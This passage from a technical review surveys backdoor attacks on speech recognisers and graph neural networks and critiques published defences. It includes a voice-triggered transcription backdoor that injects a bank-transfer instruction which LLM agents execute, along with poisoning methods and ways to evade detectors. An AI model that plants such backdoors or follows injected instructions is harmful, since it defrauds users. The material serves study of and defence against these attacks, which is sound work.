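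Whisper and Parakeet were much more selective, but people with similar voices could still set off the Whisper backdoors. For each target, Krčo and colleagues tested 20 clips from each of the 16 people whose speaker embeddings were closest to the target's. The backdoor for Naomi Watts on Whisper-medium fired on 10.9% of these clips, and ten of the 16 people set it off at least once. The backdoor for Sheen had almost no false activations.

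A low average rate of false triggers can hide a high rate for a few people. Among speakers with Dench's accent, the backdoor in Whisper-large fired falsely on 22 clips, or 6.9% of the total. All 22 came from two people, and the backdoor fired on more than half of their clips. Either of them would find the transcriber useless, though most other users would notice no problem.

### Noise, echoes and telephones

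Because the trigger is in the voice, it should survive any distortion that leaves the speech intelligible. The success rate for Dench on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise at 10 dB, and to 83.5% with simulated echoes that had a reverberation time of 0.3 seconds. The echo test was mild, since even the smallest of Chen and colleagues' five rooms had a reverberation time of 0.56 seconds.

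Limiting the audio to the telephone band reduced the average success rate to 53.2%. The standard deviation across the three training runs was 49 points, so one run must have failed almost completely, one must have worked nearly every time, and the third must have succeeded about 60% of the time. Krčo and colleagues suggest that some of the vocal cues lie outside the telephone band. This may be true, but one of their models evidently worked without those cues. An attacker could test several trained copies over a phone line and release the one that worked.

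### Changing what the target said

A fixed phrase such as "I am hacked" is easy to measure but would reveal the attack the first time the target used the system. Adding or removing a negation is much harder to spot. If the target says "I didn't approve the payment", the transcript reads "I did approve the payment". The model has to learn an edit that depends on the sentence, from training transcripts that each differ from the speech by only one or two words.

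On Whisper-medium, the backdoor made the intended edit in 35.0% of the clips where an edit was possible, while a clean model made the same edit by mistake in 3.4%. The attack also made ordinary transcription worse, raising the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%. A routine accuracy test would therefore probably raise suspicion, even though the individual edits are subtle.

With the third payload, the backdoored model transcribes the target's words and then adds an instruction to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues passed these transcripts to agents, language models that can carry out actions such as bank transfers, in a simulated banking environment. The agents received each transcript as the user's own message, so there was little to indicate that the user hadn't made the request.

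Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of Dench's clips and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B in 77.4%. The published execution rates count only transcripts in which the insertion had worked. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often her speech would lead to a transfer:

| Agent | Executed after insertion, Whisper | Estimate for all clips, Whisper | Executed after insertion, Qwen | Estimate for all clips, Qwen |
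|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |

The abstract gives different figures, 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for execution. These equal 31 and 28 out of 32, the largest number of transcripts the agents received from any one training run, so the abstract may describe a single run or an earlier, smaller test.

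Even the lowest estimate, 38%, is serious, because the attacker needs only one transfer to go through. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may behave differently. Asking the user to confirm each transfer would stop the attack if the confirmation didn't pass through the same backdoored model.

### What a transcript leaves out

A filter that checks only transcripts can't find the trigger, because a transcript leaves out the voice. An audio filter has little to detect either, because the recording is ordinary speech with nothing added. Testing the model on thousands of other people's recordings would also miss the backdoor if it were selective enough.

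The effect shows in the transcript, but a reader would have to compare it with the recording to find a changed negation. Krčo and colleagues told the Qwen models to transcribe the speech and gave the transcripts to separate agents. They didn't test an audio language model that acts directly on speech and leaves no transcript.

The attacker doesn't need to be present when the target speaks, but has to control the model's fine-tuning beforehand, have recordings of the target, and get the target to use the altered model. For the bank transfer, they also have to know that an agent with access to an account will receive the transcripts. Someone who could only contribute training data might manage the fixed-phrase attack, which doesn't need the first phase. But the repeated clips of Dench total four hours of speech with false transcripts, which would be hard to add to someone else's dataset unnoticed.

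### Retraining the model or disguising the voice

Krčo and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on correctly transcribed speech. They used either VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, or VoxCeleb with or without the target's own recordings. The table shows how often the backdoor still fired on the target's speech.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
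|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

On Whisper-medium, almost any further training removed the backdoor, so the attack mainly threatens people who use a downloaded model without training it further. The Qwen backdoors were more persistent, and only training on the target's own speech removed both completely. A defender usually doesn't know who the target is, but a company worried that its chief executive might be targeted could add correctly transcribed recordings of that person to the training data as a precaution.

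Voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker before the audio reaches the model, works without retraining. One method, McAdams, shifts the resonances that give a voice its character but keeps the person's rhythm and intonation. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9%. A second method, ASR-BN, generates the same words in a different voice and reduced the success rate to at most 0.6%.

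An attacker who expects anonymisation can include anonymised clips of the target in the second phase. In tests of this approach, the backdoor fired on 74.0% to 99.1% of the target's clips after McAdams anonymisation and on 52.6% to 90.5% after ASR-BN anonymisation. In seven of the eight tests, this success rate was higher than the original backdoor's rate on the target's voice without anonymisation.

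Oddly, disguising a voice makes it a better trigger. The models may have learned to respond to traces of the anonymisation software, in which case the backdoor might fire for everyone whose voice the system disguises. The table of these results does not include the false activation rate for other people's anonymised speech, which would show whether the attack still singles out one person.

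## Detecting and removing audio backdoors

Disguising voices helps only if the trigger is a voice. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs more general methods, and the choice depends on whether they can access the training data, the model's weights or only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Screening the training clips

Poisoned clips usually have false labels, so a developer could transcribe every clip with a second, trusted recogniser and flag those whose transcripts don't match their labels. This wouldn't help against attackers who keep the labels correct.

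Other checks look for traces of the trigger. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), which proposes an attack, points out that automatic speech-quality models such as NISQA can distinguish clips with added perturbations from clean ones. Speaker-verification models and pitch trackers can also reveal an abnormal voice or pitch.

How well a quality check works depends on the trigger. It would catch a raised pitch with a masked tone, but not the trigger designed by Xiong and colleagues. Their trigger is an audio filter that delays some frequencies more than others but leaves the strength of each unchanged. With their settings, the delay works out at about 12 milliseconds near 4,000 Hz and far less elsewhere. On NISQA, 94.6% of recordings with the trigger scored above 3, compared with 94.7% of clean ones.

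Filtering by speaker embedding is similarly narrow. It caught *MasterKey*'s triggers because they had to resemble an average voice, and most triggers don't.

### Repairing a finished model

A defender with the model's weights can look for the attacker's target label. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would push all inputs to it. A label that needs an unusually small change gets a high anomaly index, and the method flags anything above 2. In the test by Xiong and colleagues, the true target scored only 1.71, and several other labels scored about as high or higher. Neural Cleanse may have missed the target because it searches for a pattern added to the input, while the trigger in this test works as a filter.

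The alternative is to repair the model without finding the trigger, by pruning neurons that are nearly inactive on clean speech or by fine-tuning on clean examples. Xiong and colleagues found that pruning weakened the backdoor substantially only when it also noticeably reduced clean accuracy. Fine-tuning for 50 passes over 5% of the clean training data left the attack's success rate almost unchanged. The trigger never appears in clean clips, so training on them does little to change how the network responds to it.

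Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to supply a reason. They first switched off one neuron at a time in backdoored networks and measured how this affected the loss on clean and triggered clips. The neurons that supported the backdoor tended to have larger gradients on clean clips than neurons that served only the ordinary task. They therefore fine-tuned with a penalty on large gradients:

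$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\big\|_2$$

Minimising the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large network. The method instead computes the ordinary gradient, takes a small trial step that increases the loss, and computes the gradient again there. It then updates the original weights using 30% of the first gradient plus 70% of the second.

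The defender needs the weights and 5% of the clean training data. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then average clean accuracy, on ten command words with 10% of the training clips poisoned.

| Network and number of attacks | No defence | Fine-pruning | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
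| ResNet, 5 | 91.7%, 94.5% | 25.0%, 31.6% | 9.7%, 90.4% |
| LSTM, 5 | 94.9%, 94.8% | 79.6%, 70.9% | 10.9%, 87.1% |
| Small convolutional, 3 | 99.6%, 90.6% | 65.0%, 63.2% | 32.2%, 80.6% |
| KWT, 2 | 96.0%, 91.3% | 20.2%, 71.5% | 16.6%, 84.3% |
| EAT, 2 | 99.5%, 95.5% | 0%, 10.0% | 2.9%, 95.1% |

The gradient penalty clearly did better than fine-pruning, but the latter was a suspiciously weak baseline. On EAT, fine-pruning reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten words, so the attack's success rate fell to 0% only because the network no longer worked. Fine-tuning on clean clips should normally restore much more accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues may have pruned too much or fine-tuned too little. Their main comparison also leaves out fine-tuning without the penalty, which would show how much the penalty itself contributes.

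The repair failed in some cases that the averages don't show. After the repair, the guitar-effect backdoor still worked 48.3% of the time on the small convolutional network, and Lan and colleagues' learned noise still worked 33.1% of the time on the LSTM.

### Mixing in other clips

STRIP checks each input while the model is in use, and needs neither the training data nor the weights. The defender makes many copies of the input, mixes a different clean clip into each, and sends them all to the model. Mixing a second voice into ordinary speech should make the model's predictions less certain, but if a strong trigger is present, the model should keep giving the target label whatever the defender mixes in.

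Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP from images to sound. They measured uncertainty as the average entropy over N mixtures and M labels:

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where p_{n,i} is the probability that the model gives label i for mixture n. If the model is split 60–40 between two words, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it is 99% sure of one word and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, the entropy is 0.11 bits. The defender runs clean clips through the same procedure and sets a threshold that only a few of them, say 3%, fall below.

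This formula averages the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions across the mixtures. It doesn't measure whether the predicted label changes from one mixture to the next, although Gao and colleagues describe it partly in those terms. A clean clip that the model labels "two" with high confidence in one mixture and "seven" with high confidence in another would have low entropy and cause a false alarm.

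Gao and colleagues tested the method on spoken digits with a noise trigger, using 100 mixtures per clip. On a convolutional network, with the threshold set for a 3% false-alarm rate, the method missed 3.55% of the triggered clips, or 5.30% if clips on which the trigger had failed are included. They judged ten mixtures to be enough in practice, and running the method with ten raised the processing time from 1.58 to 2.56 milliseconds.

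STRIP relies on the trigger overriding whatever else is in the recording. This may happen even with some triggers that other defences miss. When Xiong and colleagues added other people's speech at 5 dB, their backdoor still worked 88.2% of the time, while clean accuracy fell to 49.2%. STRIP is designed to detect this pattern, but it wasn't among the defences they tested.

### What goes wrong with methods made for images

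Wang and colleagues compared STRIP with three other image defences and with their own detector, STEP. They tested the detectors on a network that identifies 251 speakers, backdoored with seven attacks in turn. They reported each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen triggered recording a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

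SCALE-UP multiplies the input by several factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It averaged 50.0%. Many audio models first normalise each recording, for example by dividing it by its largest value. For any positive factor c,

$$\frac{c\,x}{\max|c\,x|}=\frac{x}{\max|x|}$$

so the network receives exactly the same input and the test reveals nothing. On a speaker-verification model that skipped this step, SCALE-UP scored above 98%.

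NEO replaces random 100-millisecond stretches with noise, in case one contains the trigger, and it averaged 49.6%. Wang and colleagues explain that masking a short stretch can't remove an echo or an emotional tone that runs through the whole recording. This explanation doesn't cover NEO's equally poor result on shorter sounds, but a short mask would often miss those in a recording several seconds long.

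TeCo compares how robust the model's prediction is to different kinds of corruption. It averaged 22.8%, far worse than guessing, because the corruptions disturbed clean speech more than they disturbed most of the triggers. Reversing its scores would have given 77.2%, but a defender without triggered examples wouldn't know to do that.

### STEP

STEP looks for predictions that change too rarely or too easily when the input is altered. It needs only the model's predicted label, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities.

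The first group of tests mixes the input x with a random clean recording:

$$\tilde x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{rand}}$$

For each of three values of α, STEP uses five random recordings and measures what share of them change the predicted label. The label of a recording that contains the trigger should rarely change.

The second group has 11 distortions, including added noise, room echoes, low-pass filtering and changes of speed. They alter the recording conditions but leave the words and the speaker recognisable. A good model should usually give the same answer for clean speech before and after distortion. Some triggers work only in a precise acoustic form, so a distortion can disable them and return the prediction to the true label. STEP records a 1 for each distortion that changes the predicted label and a 0 for each that doesn't.

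Every recording therefore has a profile of three shares and another of 11 ones and zeros. For each kind of profile, Wang and colleagues train a one-class support vector machine on clean recordings alone. It learns what clean profiles look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. STEP rescales the two scores to lie between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$s=(1-\beta)\,s_{\text{distort}}+\beta\,s_{\text{mix}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{distort}}+1/\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}}$$

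where σ² is a score's variance on clean recordings. The steadier score counts for more. If its variance is 0.01 and the other's is 0.04, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

The table also gives the equal error rate, here for false alarms and missed triggers.

| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STRIP, equal error rate | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.77% | 0.51% |
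| Raised pitch and masked tone | 91.61% | 97.34% | 14.51% | 8.47% |
| Emotional prosody | 76.56% | 97.65% | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| JingleBack | 88.42% | 94.96% | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Everyday sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 13.54% | 4.54% |

(The recordings had a sampling rate of 16 kHz, so the last tone can't have been ultrasonic when it reached the model.)

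STRIP is as good as STEP against added sounds but much worse against triggers that alter the speech itself. STEP does better on those triggers because of its distortions. With mixing alone, STEP's AUROC was 56.61% for emotional prosody and 58.13% for room echo. With distortions alone, it was about 94% for both, but only 89.52% for the sine tone.

STEP also worked on other models after Wang and colleagues retrained its detectors on clean recordings for each one. The AUROC was 98.32% on a different speaker-identification network, ECAPA-TDNN, and 97.5% when they kept the original type of network but switched the task to recognizing command words. When they changed both the network and the task, it fell to 92.6% on a convolutional network and 91.5% on a recurrent one, with equal error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%, more than twice the original average. STEP scored 99.8% against the tone clusters that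 Zhai and colleagues used to attack speaker verification.

All seven attacks in the main comparison poisoned 20% of the training data, while many of the attacks in earlier sections needed 1% or less. A network trained on so many triggered examples may be more likely to keep responding to the trigger after the input is mixed with other audio, which would make the attack easier for mixing tests to detect. Results at 1% poisoning would be more informative.

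Wang and colleagues' playback test has a bigger gap because none of its 180 recordings was clean. STEP flagged every recording on which the attack had worked, but a detector that flagged everything recorded in that room would have done just as well. STEP may have been doing this, since its baseline for normal came from clean reference recordings. Speech that already has echoes and noise may change label more readily when STEP adds further distortion.

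### Cleaning a suspicious recording

Rejecting flagged recordings also turns away honest users, so some defences try to remove the trigger and let the model answer. The tests on Whisper showed that keeping only the speech works against some added sounds. Wen and colleagues describe a system that protects voice-identification models by running suspicious recordings through speech enhancement.

Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, first presented at a conference in 2024, combine detection with cleaning. Their detector is a version of STRIP that adjusts the loudness of each added clip p to the input x:

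$$x'=x+\alpha p,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{\,q/10}\,\sum_t p(t)^2}}$$

With q set to 10 dB, the added clip always has a tenth of the input's power, so a loud clip can't drown out a quiet command. With 1% of the training clips poisoned and a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, the detector missed at most 0.75% of triggered command words on a convolutional network and 2.55% to 6.5% on an LSTM.

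A second network then cleans the flagged clips. It divides the spectrogram into small cells of time and frequency and predicts a mask, keeping cells where the speech is stronger than the trigger and setting the rest to zero. These are the results for command words on the convolutional network:

| Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on cleaned triggered clips | Accuracy lost on clean clips |
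|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.3%, 2.3% | 61.1% | 36.5 points |
| Environmental noise | 98.8%, 4.1% | 87.0% | 10.6 points |
| 6 kHz tone | 99.1%, 2.7% | 94.1% | 3.3 points |

The tone fills few cells of the spectrogram, so masking it removes little speech. Random noise is spread across the spectrogram, so masking it also removes many of the cells that carry the word. Xin and Lv call their 6 kHz tone ultrasonic and inaudible, but it is well within the range of human hearing. The last column matters only for clean clips that the detector flags by mistake. If it flags 5% of clean clips, even the loss of 36.5 points lowers overall accuracy by less than two points. A trigger such as a slower or sadder voice adds no separate sound to mask.

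The cleaner is harder to train than to use, because a real defender doesn't have the untouched version of an attacker's recording, and another clip of the same word won't line up with it cell by cell. Xin and Lv trained theirs on 100 triggered clips that the detector had caught, paired with clean clips that usually had the same label.

### One triggered input in 100,000

An error rate of 4.5% looks low until one considers how rarely anyone would use a backdoor. Suppose a voice service receives a million recordings and ten of them contain the trigger. A detector that catches 95.5% of triggered recordings and falsely flags 4.5% of clean ones would find nine or ten of the ten. It would also flag about 45,000 harmless recordings. The probability that an alarm is real is

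$$\frac{0.955\times 0.00001}{0.955\times 0.00001+0.045\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 4,700.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the detector on about 300,000 clean recordings and get no false alarms.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. A voice assistant could ask the user to repeat the command, which would happen about once a day to someone who gives 20 commands a day. A bank that had an employee review each alarm would probably soon switch the detector off. At this rate, Xin and Lv's cleaner would need about ten million recordings for the detector to catch 100 triggered clips, which would be mixed in with half a million false alarms.

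The same detector might be more useful on the training set, where triggers are far more common. If 100 of 10,000 clips are poisoned, the developer could train a model on all of them, run the detector on each clip, delete what it flags and train again. With the same error rates, this would remove about 95 poisoned clips and 450 clean ones. The remaining five or so poisoned clips would be about 0.05% of the data, too few for most of the attacks described so far. But the detector might be less accurate on training clips, because a model can memorise them and may then respond to them differently.

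### If the attacker knows the defence

Gao and colleagues argue that weakening a trigger to get past STRIP also makes it less effective. In their tests, many of the triggered clips that escaped detection had failed to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a trigger must be present throughout the signal to survive distortion, so it will tend to dominate mixtures, where STEP can detect it. They acknowledge that this is still an open problem, and they didn't test an attack designed to evade STEP.

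Both arguments leave out the attacker's influence over what the model learns. An attacker could add correctly labeled training clips that contain the trigger and a second voice, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger when another voice is present. They could also add noise and echoes to other triggered clips and give those the target label, so that the backdoor survives distortion. These additions would take more poisoned clips and might lower the attack's success rate, but they wouldn't require a different trigger.

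The other defences also have weaknesses. An attacker who controls training could apply Zhou and colleagues' gradient penalty while planting the backdoor, so that the neurons behind it no longer stand out. Zhou and colleagues tested seven existing attacks, none of which was designed to resist the penalty. Against SpeechGuard, an attacker could choose a trigger that changes the voice instead of adding a sound. Xin and Lv tested only fixed sounds.

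Krčo and colleagues' success against voice anonymisation is a reason to take such attackers seriously.

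## How graph neural networks are backdoored

In a graph, a trigger is a change to the nodes, the links or the features that describe each node, such as an account's age or an atom's element.

### Message passing

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, its features. In every layer, each node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, write the update as

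$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(l)}\,\phi\big(h_v^{(l)},\{h_u^{(l)}: u\in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

where h_v is the representation of node v after l layers, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, and φ combines the representations, for example by averaging them. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function.

Suppose each node is an account with one feature, a suspicion score, and a layer only averages a node's score with its neighbours' scores. Account A has a score of 0.9 and two neighbours, B at 0.8 and C at 0.7. After one layer, A's representation is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. An attacker now links three new accounts, each with a score of 0, to A and to one another. The average becomes 2.4/6 = 0.4, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would now label A as honest.

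B also has a neighbour D, with a score of 0.6. The table gives each representation without and with the trigger nodes.

| Account | Links away from the trigger nodes | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.79, 0.44 |
| B | 2 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.62 |
| C | 2 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| D | 3 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.73 |

Information moves one link per layer, so a two-layer network can't carry the trigger's influence to D. (A common design, the graph convolutional network or GCN, also weights each message by the number of links at both ends. Attaching nodes to A then weakens what A sends to B, and the effect can reach one link further.)

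This example needs no backdoor, because enough low-scoring neighbours would mislead an honest network too. With a backdoor, a smaller change is enough.

### Classifying graphs and classifying nodes

In graph classification, each example is a separate graph, such as a molecule to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. After the last layer, the network pools the representations of all the nodes into one vector and classifies that vector. A trigger anywhere in the graph can therefore affect the prediction. An attacker who submits the graph can in principle change any part of it.

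In node classification, the examples are nodes in one large graph, such as the accounts in a payment network. The attacker owns only a few of them, and can usually add nodes and links but not edit other people's. The trigger must be close enough to the target node to affect the model's prediction for it.

### A random subgraph

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) attacked graph classification. Their trigger is a small random graph with t nodes, in which each pair is linked with probability ρ, the trigger's intended density. They insert it by picking t nodes of an existing graph at random and replacing the links among them with the trigger's links, without adding any nodes.

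By default, the trigger has 20% as many nodes as an average graph and a density of 0.8, and the poisoning rate is 5%. One dataset has 1,481 Twitter users, each represented by a graph of the user and the accounts around them. These graphs average 63 nodes, so the trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 links. The other two datasets cover Bitcoin transactions, where the trigger has three nodes, and scientific collaborations, where it has 15.

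The study includes the controls that many audio papers lack. The table shows how often graphs from other classes received the target label, which is "genuine" for Twitter and "legitimate" for Bitcoin.

| Model and input | Bitcoin | Twitter | Collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Clean model, trigger | 51% | 24% | 52% |
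| Backdoored model, trigger | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The backdoor clearly has an effect, but on the Bitcoin and collaboration datasets it adds only 27 and 23 points to the effect of the same rewiring on a clean model. The classifiers were also weak. Their accuracy on clean graphs was 71% to 78% before the attack and two or three points lower after it.

The networks seem to have learned to recognize an unusually dense patch of the graph rather than the patch's exact shape. On Twitter graphs, the attack succeeded 81% of the time when each graph got a new random trigger, and 82% when every graph got the same one. When Zhang and colleagues put the trigger on nodes that already had many links among them, the success rate fell to 28%.

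### A trigger fitted to each graph

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) presents the Graph Trojaning Attack, which makes a different trigger for every graph. As in FAB, the attack on speech encoders, the attacker alters a pretrained network and publishes it for developers to build on. The attack therefore works on the network's representations instead of final labels.

A generator builds the trigger from a region of the graph. It encodes each node in the region together with its surroundings, then links two nodes if their transformed encodings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and computes new features for each node. A search finds the region that the trigger can replace with the fewest changes to links. Because the trigger and the best region depend on each other, the program updates them in turn.

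The generator and the network also depend on each other, which leads to a two-level optimisation:

$$g^*=\arg\min_g\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g),g\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^*(g)=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,g)$$

The loss ℓ_atk measures how far the representations of triggered graphs are from those of the target class. The loss ℓ_ret measures how far the altered network's representations of clean graphs are from the original network's. Solving the inner problem fully after every change to the trigger would take too long, so the program updates the network for a few steps, estimates the effect of one more step, and then adjusts the generator.

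The printed definition of ℓ_ret for graph classification includes only clean graphs. The original weights already reduce it to zero, so the procedure would leave the network unchanged and only find triggers that fool a clean network. Xi and colleagues also mention periodically retraining the network on the current trigger, so their program presumably used both clean and triggered graphs in that step.

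With 1% of the data from the developer's task, the attack succeeded 98.0% and 99.8% of the time on two sets of molecules, and 100% on graphs of the function calls in Windows programs. It also succeeded 99.0% and 96.4% of the time on a public network that other researchers had pretrained on 456,000 molecules.

Node classification was harder to attack, even though the attacker had access to the whole graph and the classifier. The attacker replaced chosen regions of the graph with triggers and tried to change the label of every unlabelled node within reach. This worked for 89.7% of those nodes in a Bitcoin network and 69.1% in a network of Facebook pages. When the attacker used a single trigger for all regions, with optimised links and features, the rates were 68.6% and 59.6%.

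### Triggers that carry over to other networks

An attacker who only supplies data doesn't know which network the victim will train. Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, train a surrogate GCN and use it to choose which links to change. For each graph they want to poison, they set the label to the target and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every possible link. A positive gradient means that strengthening the link would make the target label less likely. Each pair of nodes u and v gets the score

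$$S(u,v)=\nabla_{uv}\,(2a_{uv}-1)$$

where a_uv is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't. An existing link with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.3, so deleting it should help the attacker. A missing link with a gradient of −0.4 scores 0.4, so adding it should help more. The program changes the five links with the highest scores.

Yang and colleagues compared this attack, TRAP, with the two earlier ones on four kinds of network. All three attackers could only poison the data, with triggered graphs equal to 5% of each dataset. These are averages of the published success rates over four datasets:

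| Attack | GCN, same type as the surrogate | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 80.5% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| Graph Trojaning Attack | 53.9% | 64.7% | 51.8% | 58.1% |
| Random subgraph | 48.9% | 38.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% |

The Graph Trojaning Attack lost the most effectiveness when the attacker could no longer alter the network itself. Its success rate against the GCN on the Windows call graphs was 11.8%, whereas Xi and colleagues had reported 100% with that access.

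Changing five links barely alters a call graph with 1,850 links, but the fingerprint graphs in the same study average only 7.6 links. Changing five there alters most of the graph, so the claim that the triggers are unnoticeable is hard to accept. As with Lan and colleagues' learned noise, some of TRAP's success may come from changes that would also mislead a clean model.

### Changing only the features

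*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called ABARC. When the task is to classify whole graphs, ABARC changes the features of nodes but not the links between them. It picks a share of the nodes at random and sets each of their features to the graph's average plus an offset. The offset is as large as three rules allow: the new value must stay within the range found in the graph, whole numbers must stay whole, and the altered features must keep a minimum cosine similarity to the originals.

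When the model classifies single nodes, the attack first uses GNNExplainer to estimate which features matter most to a prediction, then changes those features. Averaging dilutes the change, so in the example above, altering A's own score would move its representation by only a third of that amount. The attack therefore also deletes some of the target node's links. Dong and colleagues report success rates above 94%, even against a defence that randomises the input.

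Their worked example shows how little the three rules guarantee. It gives two atoms of a ten-atom molecule identical new features, including coordinates, so both atoms end up at the same point in space. The printed atomic numbers are also impossible. They average 1.7 with a maximum of 10, so the other nine atoms total 7, but nine atoms would total at least 9 even if all were hydrogen. The numbers are probably codes for elements, in which case averaging them has no chemical meaning.

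### Reusable subgraphs

A victim may also use a training method the attacker didn't expect. Supervised training uses labels throughout. Contrastive training first teaches the network, without labels, to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same graph. Prompt-based training keeps a pretrained network fixed and learns a small addition to its input for each new task.

*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) showed that earlier attacks rarely remain effective when the learning paradigm changes. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, the Graph Trojaning Attack succeeded 88.8% of the time on a supervised GCN, but 31.5% on a contrastive model and 21.3% on a prompt-based one.

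Their own attack, CP-GBA, builds a stock of triggers from the graph itself:

1. Train a clean GCN and sample small subgraphs around nodes of the target class.
2. Group the subgraphs by their representations and keep one typical example from each group.
3. Attach to each node being poisoned the trigger whose nodes resemble it most, and give the node the target label.
4. Train a classifier and prompts on the poisoned graph while holding the triggers fixed.
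5. Hold the classifier and prompts fixed and adjust the triggers so that more nodes receive the target label. Repeat the last two steps.

The attack used only twenty triggers of five nodes each. Averaged over the three kinds of training, it succeeded 92% to 96% of the time on four datasets, compared with 63% to 73% for the best earlier attack on each. One of those earlier attacks, from *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), generates triggers that resemble the nodes they attach to.

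However, the attacked prompt-based models were poor even without a backdoor. On Pubmed, which has three classes, a clean one was right only 43.3% of the time. Misleading a model that barely beats guessing achieves little, so the results on supervised and contrastive models matter more.

Liu and Li credit prompt-based optimisation for the attack's wide reach, but the evidence is unclear. On Cora, a citation network, the success rate was up to 95.5% when they optimised the triggers with prompts and 83.7% with a supervised GCN. The clean accuracies in those two tests were 34.3% and 82.4%, so the victim models apparently differed too. Their mathematical argument shows at most that some graph would produce the desired output, not that attaching five nodes can create that graph.

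### What an attacker can change in the world

Most of these experiments produce a trigger by editing a table of ones and zeros. The work needed to produce one in the real world depends on what the graph represents.

On a social network, an attacker can open accounts and have them follow one another. This roughly fits CP-GBA, whose triggers are new nodes, and Liu and Li describe fake users in data that others later collect. But the attack also requires relabeling the real accounts that the fake users attach to, and creating fake users doesn't let the attacker do that. The random subgraph is harder to produce because it rewrites the connections among 13 existing accounts. Unless the attacker controls those accounts, they would have to get strangers to follow and unfollow one another.

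In a payment or citation graph, an attacker can add edges by sending Bitcoin or publishing papers that cite a target, but can't erase recorded transactions or delete references from papers already in print. The attacker also can't choose node features freely. If the features record which words a paper contains, the attacker has to write a plausible paper with those words, and an optimised feature vector may not match any possible text.

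A rewired molecule must remain chemically valid and keep the property the attacker wants to hide. If rewiring makes a toxic molecule harmless, a model that classifies it as harmless is correct.

| Trigger | What the attacker edits | Limits it respects |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | Links among existing nodes | None beyond the trigger's size |
| Graph Trojaning Attack | Links and features in one region | Few changes to links; rules of the original input in one separate test |
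| TRAP | Five links, added or deleted | Number of changes |
| ABARC | Features, and links when classifying nodes | Range, number type and similarity |
| CP-GBA | New nodes attached to existing ones | Trigger size and similar features |

In the most relevant test, Xi and colleagues used inputs that a program converts into graphs and required the altered graphs to obey the rules of the original format. They report that the attack worked about as well as it did without this requirement.

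### A circuit that still works

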